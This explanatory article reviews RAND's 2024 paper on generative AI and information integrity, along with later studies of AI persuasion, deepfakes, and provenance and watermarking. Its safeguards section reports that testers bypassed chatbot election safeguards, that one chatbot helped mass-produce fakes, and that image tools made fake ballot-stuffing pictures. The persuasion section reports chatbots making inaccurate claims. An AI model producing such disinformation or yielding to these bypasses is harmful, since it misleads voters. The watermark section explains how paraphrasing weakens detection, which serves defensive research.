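# RAND's 2024 paper on generative AI threats to information integrity

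## What the RAND paper says and how it was made

Generative artificial intelligence (AI) produces text, images, audio or video on request. It became widely known in 2022, when the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E. These tools raised questions about information integrity, meaning how far the information people rely on is accurate, traceable and trustworthy.

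On 16 April 2024, RAND, a nonprofit US public policy research organisation, published a 24-page paper titled *Generative Artificial Intelligence Threats to Information Integrity and Potential Policy Responses* (Helmus and Chandra, 2024). Written for policymakers and scholars, it briefly reviews the threats that generative AI might pose and summarises policies that could reduce them.

The RAND paper starts with truth decay, RAND's name for the shrinking role of facts and analysis in public life. Helmus and Chandra write that the United States and other nations already suffered from it before 2022. Jennifer Kavanagh and Michael D. Rich described truth decay in a 2018 RAND report, and Helmus (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Deepfakes, and Disinformation*, lists their four trends: Americans disagree more about facts and about what data mean, the line between opinion and fact blurs, opinion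 and personal experience gain influence at the expense of fact, and people trust formerly respected sources less. Helmus inferred that such a public would be highly susceptible to deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered video, audio or imagery that shows a person saying or doing something they did not say or do.

Helmus and Chandra argue that generative AI makes an existing weakness worse. They separate malicious use from unwitting misuse, which roughly matches the usual distinction between disinformation, false information spread to deceive, and misinformation, false information in general. They expect consequences for elections above all, and they also worry that the tools will empower dangerous nonstate actors. Much of their concern is about influence operations, which are organised, often covert efforts to shape what a population believes, discusses or does. Such operations do not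 need AI, and Russia used ordinary memes in the one it aimed at the 2016 US election.

### A review of other people's evidence

The RAND paper belongs to Expert Insights, a series of what RAND calls "perspectives", which are experts' overviews of timely policy issues. RAND catalogues the paper as commentary and numbers its research reports separately. Helmus and Chandra examined "a variety of published resources" on the threats, along with papers on policy options, and gathered no data of their own.

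Readers of a review have to ask which sources the reviewers picked and how good those sources were, because a review has no measurement of its own that a sceptic could repeat. Another RAND perspective that Helmus and Chandra wrote with two colleagues the same month, *The 2024 U.S. Election, Trust, and Technology* (Posard et al., 2024), gives some idea of the sources they use. It draws on court cases, Gallup polls and an intelligence assessment. But it relies on a National Public Radio story for its account of an experiment on AI-written propaganda by Georgetown and Stanford researchers, and on the news site Axios for a test of OpenAI's model GPT-4.

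The RAND paper surveys other people's proposals but doesn't say which one policymakers should adopt first. On the opening page, Helmus and Chandra write that they "avoid offering specific recommendations" and try to summarise the strengths and limitations of major proposals. That describes the paper better than RAND's advertisement, which promises "tangible and detailed whole-of-government and societal solutions" that would mitigate the risks at scale.

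Both authors have been much more forthcoming elsewhere. Helmus, who had worked on Russian propaganda at RAND, wrote the 2022 primer on deepfakes from published literature and consultations with 12 experts on disinformation, and ended it with five recommendations. Chandra led product safety for DALL-E at OpenAI and work against disinformation and influence operations at LinkedIn before taking up a fellowship at RAND. In *Analyzing Harms from AI-Generated Images and Safeguarding Online Authenticity* (Chandra, 2024), she argued that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that helps develop technical standards, must lead on standards for marking AI images. She wrote that paper at RAND, with Helmus as one of its reviewers, but by the time it appeared on 13 March 2024 she had become senior AI policy adviser at NIST, which is relevant when judging her confidence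 in the agency. The election paper sets three priorities for federal officials.

These companion papers show how the two authors reason about particular threats and policies. A view in one of them is specific to that paper and its date, and may not be the joint position of April 2024.

### The threats

Posard and colleagues name three ways AI helps someone deceive the public. Realistic fake photographs, audio and video may make disinformation more persuasive. AI also writes enough material for very large campaigns at little cost. Its fluent writing hides where a message comes from, which should help foreign governments that lack staff who write good English and know American culture.

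AI-generated text is a threat mainly because it helps propaganda operators post at scale and avoid detection. A large language model (LLM) is a generative AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text, and an operator can use one to fill social media accounts, blogs and discussion boards without paying a person to write each post. Helmus compares the result to barrage jamming, an electronic warfare technique in which an adversary blinds a radar with noise. Accounts with the marks of Chinese state propaganda had already flooded the hashtag #Xinjiang in a similar way, so a reader looking for news of human rights abuses in the region was as likely to find tweets about its cotton. An operator could use an LLM to produce such noise with less labour, or to bury an embarrassing news story in search results under invented ones. The LLM would also make fewer of the language mistakes that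 help investigators spot foreign operators.

The election paper cites good evidence that such text is easy to get. NewsGuard, a company that rates the credibility of websites, asked ChatGPT to write 100 false narratives and got 80 of them; GPT-4 later complied every time. As evidence that such text can persuade, Posard and colleagues cite two experiments with GPT-3, an older OpenAI model. In the Georgetown and Stanford study, propaganda written by the model significantly influenced participants' opinions. In the other, people were slightly less likely to recognise a tweet as false if AI had written it. Neither result shows how many people would come across such text or read it outside an experiment.

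Images may have a more direct effect. Chandra cites research that found people respond more viscerally to pictures than to text online, and that a picture can make the statement beside it seem truer. Commercial image generators let anyone with an internet connection make such pictures by typing a description. Her example, also used in the election paper, is a fake photograph of an explosion at the Pentagon that briefly went viral in May 2023. Chandra is at least as worried about the effect on genuine photographs, because people have less reason to treat any image as proof if fakes circulate with no record of their origin.

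Helmus also discusses a less conspicuous use of generated images, as profile pictures for fake accounts. Propagandists used to steal these pictures from real people, and researchers could find the original with a reverse image search. That doesn't work for a generated face, because there is no original to find. Facebook found dozens of state-sponsored accounts with such faces. In a separate case on LinkedIn, experts concluded that the photograph of "Katie Jones", a supposed think-tank fellow, was also generated and was part of a state-run spying operation.

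Helmus's audio cases are frauds rather than political operations. In one, the head of a British energy firm sent €220,000 to a Hungarian account because a voice he thought was his boss's told him to. The voice was allegedly produced with voice-cloning software. Posard and colleagues apply the idea to politics in a fictional scenario written for officials to rehearse. In it, a cyberattack shuts down water supplies in two swing states just before an election, and thousands of accounts then share a fake conference call in which the president and state governors discuss collecting the ballots of people who fail to vote.

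Much of the 2022 primer is about deepfake video. Following the researcher Christoffer Waldemarsson, Helmus lists four ways it could do damage: by swaying a close election on its eve, deepening social divisions, lowering trust in institutions such as the police and the courts, and undermining journalism. Journalism can suffer even without a deepfake, because a politician caught on a genuine recording can dismiss it as fake. This advantage to the politician is called the liar's dividend, a term Brookings credits to the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron. Helmus thought people in developing countries could fare worse because many live in fragile democracies with more ethnic conflict, and because Facebook reportedly spent only 13 per cent of its moderation budget on users outside the United States.

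Helmus also acknowledged that the worst had not happened. Some commentators had confidently predicted that a deepfake would disrupt the 2020 US election, but none did. One reason was that convincing deepfakes took a lot of money, time and skill. A series of fake Tom Cruise clips posted on TikTok in 2021 required many hours of footage of the actor, two months of training, two graphics processors at nearly $5,800 each, a frame-by-frame check and a gifted impersonator. Anyone could use cruder methods. Somebody slowed down a recording of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, until she sounded drunk, and it went viral among people already inclined to believe it.

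Tim Hwang, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gave other reasons for doubt. An operation that takes months to prepare cannot respond to events. There is too little footage of obscure people, such as intelligence agents, to copy them. A government might face sanctions if investigators traced the video back to it. Detection software is trained on known fakes, so a careful attacker would save its best system for a decisive moment, such as the last week of a campaign. Helmus called most of these limits temporary. For still images, the cost barrier had largely disappeared by April 2024, when Posard and colleagues wrote about realistic pictures made from simple text prompts.

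Helmus and Chandra abbreviate nonconsensual pornographic deepfakes as NPD. Makers put a real person's face on a pornographic actor's body, or use software to make a clothed person in an ordinary photograph appear naked. The targets are mostly women. In 2022 Helmus described this threat as already real, while many other deepfake threats were still potential. Chandra partly blames open-source image models, which anyone can download and alter. Soon after one such model, Stable Diffusion, was released in 2022, a large online group was using it with weaker safeguards to make sexual images.

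Helmus connects this abuse to national security, because such images could be used to embarrass or blackmail candidates, journalists and intelligence officers. His example predates the technology's wide use. A Russian-backed campaign used ordinary photo editing to paste the face of Svitlana Zalishchuk, a young Ukrainian member of parliament, onto pornographic pictures. Pornographic deepfakes are a slightly awkward fit for the topic of information integrity, because the victim suffers whether or not viewers believe the image. Labeling it as AI-made therefore repairs only part of the harm. Chandra concedes this and says victims also need legal recourse against the people who make and distribute the material.

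The companion papers discuss benefits less. Chandra mentions the argument that open models let more researchers improve them and make them safer. Helmus describes a deepfake that a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made to teach the public about the technique. It shows President Nixon announcing a moon disaster that never happened. NIST likewise sees "promising potential for good" alongside the risks to trust. Uses like these count against the most sweeping remedy, keeping the tools from the public.

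### The policy options

Content moderation can begin inside the AI tool. Developers filter the training data, block certain words in users' requests, and run classifiers, which are programs that check whether a request or a finished image breaks the rules. Chandra, who had done this work at OpenAI, thinks that blocking words stops only the easy cases and that classifiers do better but are still unreliable, since neither was built to understand context. Filtering the data is also limited, because a model trained only on innocent pictures can still combine what it learned from them into a harmful one. Social media companies also share hashes, or digital fingerprints, of images they have already identified as abusive. This has worked well for terrorist material and images of child abuse, but it does little against a new political fake, because someone has to find and classify an image before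 its hash is useful.

Chandra wants transparency rules that would require the largest platforms to publish figures twice a year on harmful AI-generated images, including how many spread, how many the company took down, how many users engaged with AI-made falsehoods and where the material came from. She also supports a bill that would give vetted researchers access to platform data. Congress could do all this without first settling the dispute over Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. But she notes that Congress had introduced many platform transparency bills and passed few. A company can also count only the AI images it recognises, so the quality of its reports would depend on tools that Chandra considers unreliable or not yet widely adopted.

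She prefers provenance, a record of where content came from and how it changed afterwards. She considers watermarks, signals placed in AI output so that software can later recognise it, a useful complement. Provenance does not require anyone to guess whether a picture looks real, so better fakes do not by themselves make it obsolete. But the record survives only if every camera, editing program and website along the way preserves it, and most social media platforms strip such data from pictures when users post them, largely to protect privacy. Small news organisations in poorer countries may be unable to afford the system, and a repressive government could use it against journalists by forcing them to identify themselves. Helmus adds that photographers must turn on provenance recording before taking a picture.

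Specialists disagree about what counts as a watermark, and a watermark has to withstand attempts to remove it. People with bad intentions will also choose tools that don't add one. Chandra replies that disclosures on trusted content would still help the public decide what to believe, although she acknowledges that research on how such disclosures affect trust is inconclusive.

Detection means examining content for signs that AI made it, so it doesn't need the maker's cooperation. Both authors doubt that it can keep up. In 2018 researchers reported that people in deepfake videos blinked at an unnatural rate. Helmus recounts that deepfake makers corrected the blinking within weeks. In a Facebook contest, detection accuracy fell from 82 per cent on a public set of deepfakes to 65 per cent on examples the entrants had not seen. Chandra objects that even a good detector gives users only a probability,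 and they must work out what to do with it.

Helmus and Chandra drew different conclusions from similar doubts. Helmus recommended more investment in detection, including a shared "zoo" of known deepfakes to train the software, and suggested that the government might keep its best detectors from the public so that adversaries could not practise against them. Chandra placed the most emphasis on provenance, which Helmus had also endorsed as the last of his five recommendations.

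Media literacy is the skill of judging sources and claims, and the training that teaches it. Helmus calls the consumer's mind the last line of defence, given that governments and platforms cannot or will not limit the reach of disinformation. He cites growing evidence that training works, but describes the field as still young. In the longer term, he writes, once convincing fakes are cheap to make, teachers may have to sow mistrust of any video that lacks a provenance record. That would protect people from some deepfakes, but it would also seem to enlarge the liar's dividend. Most genuine recordings will lack such a record for years to come, so the people they embarrass could call them fake and cite what the public had been taught.

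Posard and colleagues want more immediate public education, in which officials expose influence operations while they are under way. They suggest that public awareness, combined with a unified approach across all levels of government, could be the single most important step officials take to defend an election. They worry that an administration delivering the warnings could use them against its opponents, so they prefer to use trusted nonpartisan partners and to involve state and local officials as well as federal ones.

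Legal remedies come closest to meeting the needs of victims of pornographic deepfakes. A California law lets them sue people who make and distribute the images, and Chandra wants the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, to impose costs on companies that profit from them. Election deepfakes are harder to legislate against. Helmus notes that a US law offers little protection from someone working abroad, and that the Supreme Court has held that the Constitution protects false speech, so state bans on deceptive videos of candidates might not survive a challenge. One federal bill avoided that problem by covering only deepfakes made to assist conduct that was already illegal, so critics questioned what it added.

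Chandra's larger regulatory proposal would make disclosure compulsory for AI-generated images. In 2023 the White House obtained voluntary promises on provenance and watermarking from leading AI companies. Chandra grants that a voluntary scheme encourages cooperation and leaves room for the methods to improve, but without common standards and some regulation of social media, she expects policy on image authenticity to be "a toothless endeavor". She would have NIST develop the standards and test them with companies in a regulatory sandbox, a controlled trial in which firms apply draft rules before they become final. NIST works by consensus and cannot enforce the results, so the plan would not bind companies until Congress wrote the standards into law.

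## Experiments with people: persuasion, labels and media literacy

The two GPT-3 experiments that Posard and colleagues cited in their election paper are now outdated, because developers have replaced that model several times. But the original figures show how strong the evidence was when the RAND paper came out.

### Two early studies of GPT-3

In the Georgetown and Stanford experiment, reported in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) took six short articles that journalists or researchers had linked to covert campaigns from Russia or Iran. One of the articles' claims was that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the US–Mexico border wall. The team gave GPT-3 a sentence or two from each article, along with three unrelated propaganda pieces as a guide to style, and had it write three new articles on each topic. In December 2021 they surveyed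 8,221 US adults. Each person read articles on two of the topics and, for comparison, gave an opinion on the other four without reading anything about them.

Among people who read no article, 24.4 per cent agreed with the propagandists' claim, compared with 47.4 per cent of those who read the real propaganda and 43.5 per cent of those who read GPT-3's version. GPT-3's text therefore raised agreement by 19.1 percentage points, about 83 per cent of the 23.0-point increase from the human-written text. Two of GPT-3's 18 articles never made the intended claim, and when the researchers discarded them, agreement rose to 45.6 per cent, statistically indistinguishable from the result for real propaganda. When people also improved the prompts and chose the best of three outputs on each topic, agreement reached 52.7 per cent.

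Goldstein and colleagues measured opinions right after participants read the articles, then told them that the articles came from propaganda sources, so nobody knows how long the effect would have lasted. The study is better evidence about how much labour GPT-3 saves than about how persuasive it is. Without human help, GPT-3 was slightly less persuasive than the propagandists but needed much less labour.

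The second study tested whether people can spot falsehoods written by GPT-3. Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023), in *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, gave 697 people an online quiz drawn from 220 tweets on subjects such as vaccines, climate change and 5G, half written by Twitter users and half by GPT-3. Participants recognised 92 per cent of the human-written false tweets as false, against 89 per cent of GPT-3's. Posard and colleagues reported this gap as "3-percent". They did not mention the larger gap for true tweets, where participants recognised 84 per cent of GPT-3's as true but only 72 per cent of the human ones. GPT-3 may have written more clearly, whether or not the content was true.

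When asked whether a person or GPT-3 had written a tweet, participants were right about half the time, no better than guessing. They tended to assume that the author was a person, so they identified 63 per cent of the human tweets correctly but only 37 per cent of GPT-3's.

### Chatbots that argue back

Since then, much of the research has moved from text that people read once to chatbots that hold a conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with nearly 77,000 UK adults, in which 19 models argued for set positions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points. Talking to GPT-4o was 41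 per cent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written.

Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Post-training, the further training a model gets after it has learned from bulk text, could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o that apparently differed only in post-training were 3.5 points apart, more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. The researchers also built a second model to predict which of several possible replies would be most persuasive. With its help, a small open model from Meta went from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. This is a problem for any policy that relies on the big AI companies' safeguards, because anyone can download and adapt a model of this kind.

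Telling a model to argue with facts and evidence also raised its average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Prompts based on moral appeals or sympathetic listening did worse than a plain instruction to be persuasive.

Posard and colleagues had also expected AI to help propagandists aim content at ever more specific audiences. Such targeting seems easy enough, but it adds little to persuasion. In the 2025 experiments, giving a model information about the person it was talking to increased its effect by 0.43 points on average, and no personalisation method added more than one point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two US studies in which targeted messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Interactive messages showed no clear gain either, which conflicts with the British result.

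Some evidence supports targeting. Matz and colleagues reported in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024) that people rated AI messages as more persuasive when the messages matched their politics, and were willing to donate slightly more to politicians who used them. But a rating is weaker evidence than a change of mind because, as *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* points out, people can think better of a message without moving towards its position.

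Newer models have also been more persuasive than ordinary campaign material. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with 10,417 people and found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 were about as persuasive as videos of human advocates, including real campaign advertisements. Three of the same researchers repeated the comparison with later models in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026). A video advocate raised support for an immigration policy by 13.5 percentage points compared with a group that watched something unrelated, and four chatbots raised it by 20.3 points on average.

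That second study, with 19,145 participants and seven models, also complicates the explanation of why chatbots persuade. Telling the models to use facts and evidence made Claude Sonnet 4.5 more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. Opinions shifted more in conversations where the chatbot urged people to take a concrete step, such as signing a petition, but not in those full of named sources and numbers. The researchers didn't assign these tactics at random, though, so the pattern could partly reflect which participants were already receptive.

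In the hardest test so far of AI against human persuaders, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and paid them to research issues they had chosen themselves. Compared with a neutral chat, the debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more than they did. Professional canvassers did slightly worse than the debaters. Coaching against the AI narrowed the gap between the debaters and the AI but did not close it.

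The coached debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about a minute and a half, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. This is fairly strong evidence that the AI's advantage comes from volume, at least in written conversation and with the models they used.

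### Accuracy, action and how long the effect lasts

The models were less accurate when they made more claims. Fact-checking software rated 81 per cent of their claims across the 2025 experiments as accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. When the researchers told the March 2025 GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, its accuracy fell to 62 per cent, from 78 per cent under other instructions. They estimated that a system built to be as persuasive as possible would move opinion by 15.9 points, and that nearly 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate.

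The falsehoods do not seem to have persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. However, people didn't notice the errors. In the contest with expert humans, a persuader's share of false claims had almost no relation to whether listeners felt their partner had lied.

Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, describe experiments that Lin and colleagues ran around real elections. In one, more than 2,300 Americans talked to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, and support for the chatbot's candidate rose by two to three points on a 100-point scale. Shifts on policy issues were much larger, probably because people already had firm views of both candidates. Across countries and models, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made substantially more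 inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones, even though the researchers had told the models to stick to facts.

Influence operations may try to change what people do as well as what they believe. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. People who talked to a persuasive model were more likely to sign than those who had a neutral AI chat, by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second. The strategies that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Arguing from information was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of eight for getting people to sign. Most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported the cause, so a model might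 help a campaign without winning it any new supporters.

These effects fade, but often not completely. After one month, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained in the 2025 British experiments, and about a third remained in the election experiments. In the longest follow-up, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from the contest with expert humans again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. In a separate test, AI was much better than canvassers at raising money for charity, but neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

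### Spotting deepfakes

The experiments on deepfakes are older and fewer. In his 2022 primer, Helmus cited a review that found only 21 experiments on how deepfakes affect real users, and he judged their results conflicting. In one experiment, realistic deepfakes routinely fooled people who had overrated their ability to detect them. Another suggested that people often did better than detection software.

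People can also believe a fake video without changing their attitudes much. Helmus describes a study by Wittenberg and colleagues, with more than 7,000 participants, in which people were more likely to think an event had happened if they saw a fake video of it than if they read a fake account. The videos had only small effects on attitudes and intentions. Barari and colleagues found that deepfakes were no better than headlines or audio at convincing people of invented scandals. All of this research predates today's video generators, so it is better evidence of how little video persuades people than of whether they could now recognise a fake.

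### Labels and literacy training

Labels meant to make people more careful with AI-made content have made little difference in several experiments. In the first of their 2025 experiments, Chen and colleagues had a chatbot argue that undocumented immigrants should qualify for lower tuition fees at state colleges, introducing itself to some participants as an AI and to others as a human. On a five-point scale, the difference in its effect was 0.00 immediately afterwards and 0.018 five weeks later, which is well within the margin of error. The researchers cite three other studies in which authorship labels made little difference. The election experiments fit this pattern, since participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

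Disclosure did not protect people from persuasion, but it also did not make them dismiss everything the chatbot told them. Chen and colleagues did not ask participants to separate true claims from false ones, and there is little reason to expect a label to help with that, because it shows where a message came from, not whether it is accurate. Chandra's main hope was for disclosures that authenticate genuine content, which this experiment did not test.

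Media literacy training can have the opposite problem of making people doubt real news. Farooq and de Vreese (2025), in *(Generative) AI and Disinformation*, summarise a trial in which Tulin and colleagues showed a representative sample of Canadian adults a short video on how people use generative AI to make political disinformation. Viewers then found both disinformation and real news less credible. A version about making art with AI produced less scepticism. Training improves judgement only if belief in false stories falls by more than belief in true ones. Farooq and de Vreese don't give the size of either change, so the video may have improved people's judgement a little or may only have made them more suspicious.

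Making people more suspicious can do harm. In the GPT-3 quiz, people already rejected 22 per cent of the true tweets and accepted only 9 per cent of the false ones. A quiz about disinformation probably makes people more suspicious than usual, but for an audience with these error rates, a general warning would mostly add to the more common mistake of rejecting true tweets.

News coverage can have a similar effect. Dobber and colleagues showed Dutch participants articles about AI and disinformation, expecting some of them to rely more on journalism. None of the articles increased reliance on journalism, and the negative ones reduced trust in it.

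Specific knowledge of AI may help people more than general digital skills. In a South African experiment by Wack and Parry, it better predicted whether participants could identify a deepfake. But when the person in the video shared a participant's identity, such as their ethnic group, participants who knew more about AI were less likely to spot the fake.

The liar's dividend depends on general distrust. Helmus cites a survey experiment by Vaccari and Chadwick in which people who watched a deepfake were more likely to feel uncertain than to be deceived, and the uncertainty lowered their trust in news on social media. Together with the Canadian trial, this suggests that both deepfakes and warnings about them can create conditions that favour liars. Neither experiment included a politician denying a real recording, so they do not show how many people would believe such a denial.

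### Reaching an audience

In nearly all these experiments, researchers recruited people, usually for pay, and showed them the article, video or chatbot. Outside a survey, most people will probably ignore it.

Chen and colleagues tried to measure this in 2025 by advertising a political chatbot on Meta's platforms. They spent about $200 and got 55 conversations in which the user wrote anything. When they offered a dollar for taking part, 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement wrote at least two messages. They estimated that showing the advertisement with the dollar offer to half of all American adults would win about 57,000 votes.

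The researchers put the cost of persuading one voter at $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with conventional video advertising. This comparison is very generous to the chatbot, because it assumes that the chatbot would keep its full experimental effect in the real world while the video would keep only 1 per cent. That was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they surveyed, and the median was 14 per cent. At their price of five cents per view and a lasting effect of five percentage points in the experiment, the median estimate implies a cost of about $7 per voter for the video. On that estimate, chatbots are a far more expensive way to persuade people than ordinary advertisements, even if they lose none of their effect in the real world.

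Low take-up is less of an obstacle for a chatbot that people already use for other things, and the research on advertising for conversations doesn't apply to it. That research also doesn't apply to the flooding of social media and search results that Helmus described, which works without anyone agreeing to a conversation. Goldstein and colleagues tested the effect of a single article. Chen and colleagues did not study flooding either, but they name it as a form of AI persuasion that might turn out to be cheaper.

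## Tests of AI systems: safeguards, provenance, watermarks and detection

### Safeguards

Propagandists who rely on commercial AI tools need those tools to carry out their requests, and in 2023 the tools usually did. ChatGPT wrote most of the false narratives that NewsGuard requested, and GPT-4 wrote all of them. The same year, Logically, a company that tracks disinformation, found that image generators accepted over 85 per cent of its test prompts.

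Three years later, Norden and Harris (2026) reported in *The Second AI Election*, published in September, that testers could still easily bypass the election safeguards of six popular AI models. Another study, co-written by Lawrence Norden for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, found that safeguards worked much better for text than for images.

In the text tests, the Brennan researchers presented six chatbots with common election falsehoods, such as claims of rigged voting machines and mass voter fraud. All six rejected the claims, even when pressed, according to Ahmed (2026) in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*. The chatbots were less reliable on details. Claude correctly explained why nobody could rig an election by bribing one election worker, but wrongly added that officials count ballots only when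 party observers are present. About half of all the answers contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation, according to Hendrix's (2026) interview with Norden, *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*.

Other testers got similar results. None of the six models in ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) affirmed misleading election claims more than 4 per cent of the time. But Meta's Muse Spark gave ambiguous or hedging answers to 22 per cent of the claims, and Google's Gemini to 18 per cent. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) used 30 questions, which journalists and NewsGuard researchers based on recent false narratives from China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots did well, but some AI summaries that appear above search results did worse.

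It is hard to tell how much of this is progress. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) reports that NewsGuard's regular monitoring found ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 35 per cent of their answers to news prompts in August 2025, up from 18 per cent a year earlier. Those prompts covered different claims. Election myths may be unusually easy for chatbots because fact-checkers have debunked the same ones for years. The Brennan researchers worry about new rumours for this reason, though Norden expects most to repeat old themes.

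These tests measure something different from NewsGuard's in 2023. A chatbot that rebuts falsehoods well when asked whether they are true might still write them for a propagandist. The closest the Brennan study came to testing this was asking the chatbots to help produce fakes in bulk, which most refused to do but Grok did.

The image results were much worse. Every tool the Brennan researchers tested produced convincing fakes, including a picture of someone stuffing ballots into a drop box and a government memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. Some refusals were only partial, with the tool drawing most of the scene but leaving out the one incriminating detail. Ahmed and Doyle (2026) reported in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images* that only one company showed real improvement when the researchers repeated the tests on six image generators in October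 2026. That company appears to have been OpenAI, since ChatGPT now answered such requests with cartoons. Gemini had stopped putting a visible watermark on its pictures, and Meta AI produced a fake executive order that it had refused to make in April, though some of the text was garbled.

OpenAI's change suggests that companies could fix much of this fairly cheaply. But such fixes would not affect an operator who runs an open model, so the other policy tools have to work on fakes that already exist.

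### Provenance records

The best-known provenance standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, the BBC, Nikon and Sony. The standard covers images, audio and video.

Suppose a news photographer takes a picture with a camera that supports C2PA:

1. The camera computes a hash of the image, a short string of characters that comes out differently if anyone changes even one pixel.
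2. It attaches a record to the file, which contains the hash and details such as the time, the device and, if the photographer agrees, the place.
3. It signs the record using a private key, a secret number that only the signer should hold.
4. A website or app that displays the picture recomputes the hash and compares it with the one in the record. It uses a matching public key to check the signature, and it checks that an organisation on its list of trusted authorities has vouched for the key's owner.

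Without the signature, a forger could alter the picture, compute a new hash and overwrite the old one. The forger can't sign the new record as the photographer's camera without that camera's private key. If a newspaper later crops the picture, its editing software can add the crop to the history and sign again.

A missing provenance record proves nothing about a picture. Most cameras and programs have never added one, and a photographer may leave the feature off to protect a source. Many social media platforms strip these records, as Chandra noted, and a screenshot copies the picture without its record. NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), an assessment of the technical options, suggests that a missing record could become a warning sign in some contexts if nearly everyone used provenance records. But NIST thought most of the techniques it reviewed might be years from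 widespread use on mobile devices.

A valid record doesn't make the content true either. NIST compares the signature to notarisation because it shows that the signer attached this record to this file and that neither has changed since. The signer may still have recorded something false. A camera may sign a picture that its built-in AI has already altered. A genuine photograph of a 2019 flood can mislead people if someone posts it as a picture of a current one.

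The signature itself can also fail. Cameras often work offline, so they have to carry the key, and thieves may extract it. An attacker who compromises a trusted authority could also obtain certificates in other people's names. In *The Deepfake Challenge*, a study for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, Ball (2024) cites security researchers who found that a skilled person can attach apparently authentic C2PA data to a fake. He argues that one such forgery during a major news event could destroy public confidence in the standard.

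Provenance is therefore most useful to people who want others to check their work. A reader who trusts a newspaper can confirm that a picture came from it. But this works only if somebody checks the record. California now requires AI companies to put digital labels in the images their tools generate, and Ahmed (2026), in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law*, found that most chatbots don't look for them. Gemini, the only one in the Brennan tests that did, got better at identifying AI images as a result, and it described the data it had found without claiming to be certain.

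Norden blames part of the problem on the lack of a common format, since the law doesn't require a company to use labels that other companies' tools can read. Chandra had warned about this lack of shared standards.

### Watermarks

A watermark is part of the content, so it is harder to lose by accident than a provenance record, which is kept alongside the content. This matters for text, because people usually copy words from one program to another without the file that holds the record.

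An LLM writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and it chooses partly at random among several plausible candidates. In a scheme by John Kirchenbauer and colleagues, software uses the preceding text to divide the vocabulary into a favoured list and a disfavoured one, then nudges the model towards the favoured list. The lists change as the text goes on, so readers should notice nothing odd. A detector that knows the rule can reconstruct the lists and count how many tokens came from the favoured one. It then calculates

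z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

where T is the number of tokens, G is the number from the favoured list and γ is the share that would come from that list by chance. The top of the fraction is the surplus over the expected number, γT. The bottom is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the count would normally vary by luck.

With γ = 0.5, an unmarked passage of 200 tokens would contain 100 favoured tokens on average. If the detector counts 140, then z = 40/√50, or about 5.7. If each token in unmarked text is like a coin toss, only about one passage in 130 million would score that high.

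The signal is much weaker in short texts. If 14 of 20 tokens come from the favoured list, the share is still 70 per cent, but z is only 1.8, and about 6 per cent of unmarked passages would score at least as high. Editing also weakens the signal. If someone rewrites half of the 200-token passage in their own words, the detector should find about 70 favoured tokens in the untouched half and 50 in the new half, which lowers z to 2.8. NIST reports that in practical settings, paraphrasing greatly reduces detection of short texts but has little effect beyond about 400 words.

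Some text can't carry a watermark. "1 + 1 =", for example, has only one sensible completion, so the model can't favour one answer over another. The same problem affects, to a lesser degree, any passage with few suitable wordings.

These limits matter for the flooding of social media that Helmus described. According to Ball, a watermark is detectable in an essay but usually not in a text as short as a tweet. But NIST describes a mathematical proof that detection improves rapidly as a detector gets more independent samples from the same source, even after paraphrasing has removed most of the signal. An investigator who can tie hundreds of posts to one account may therefore detect AI-generated text that a user looking at one post would miss.

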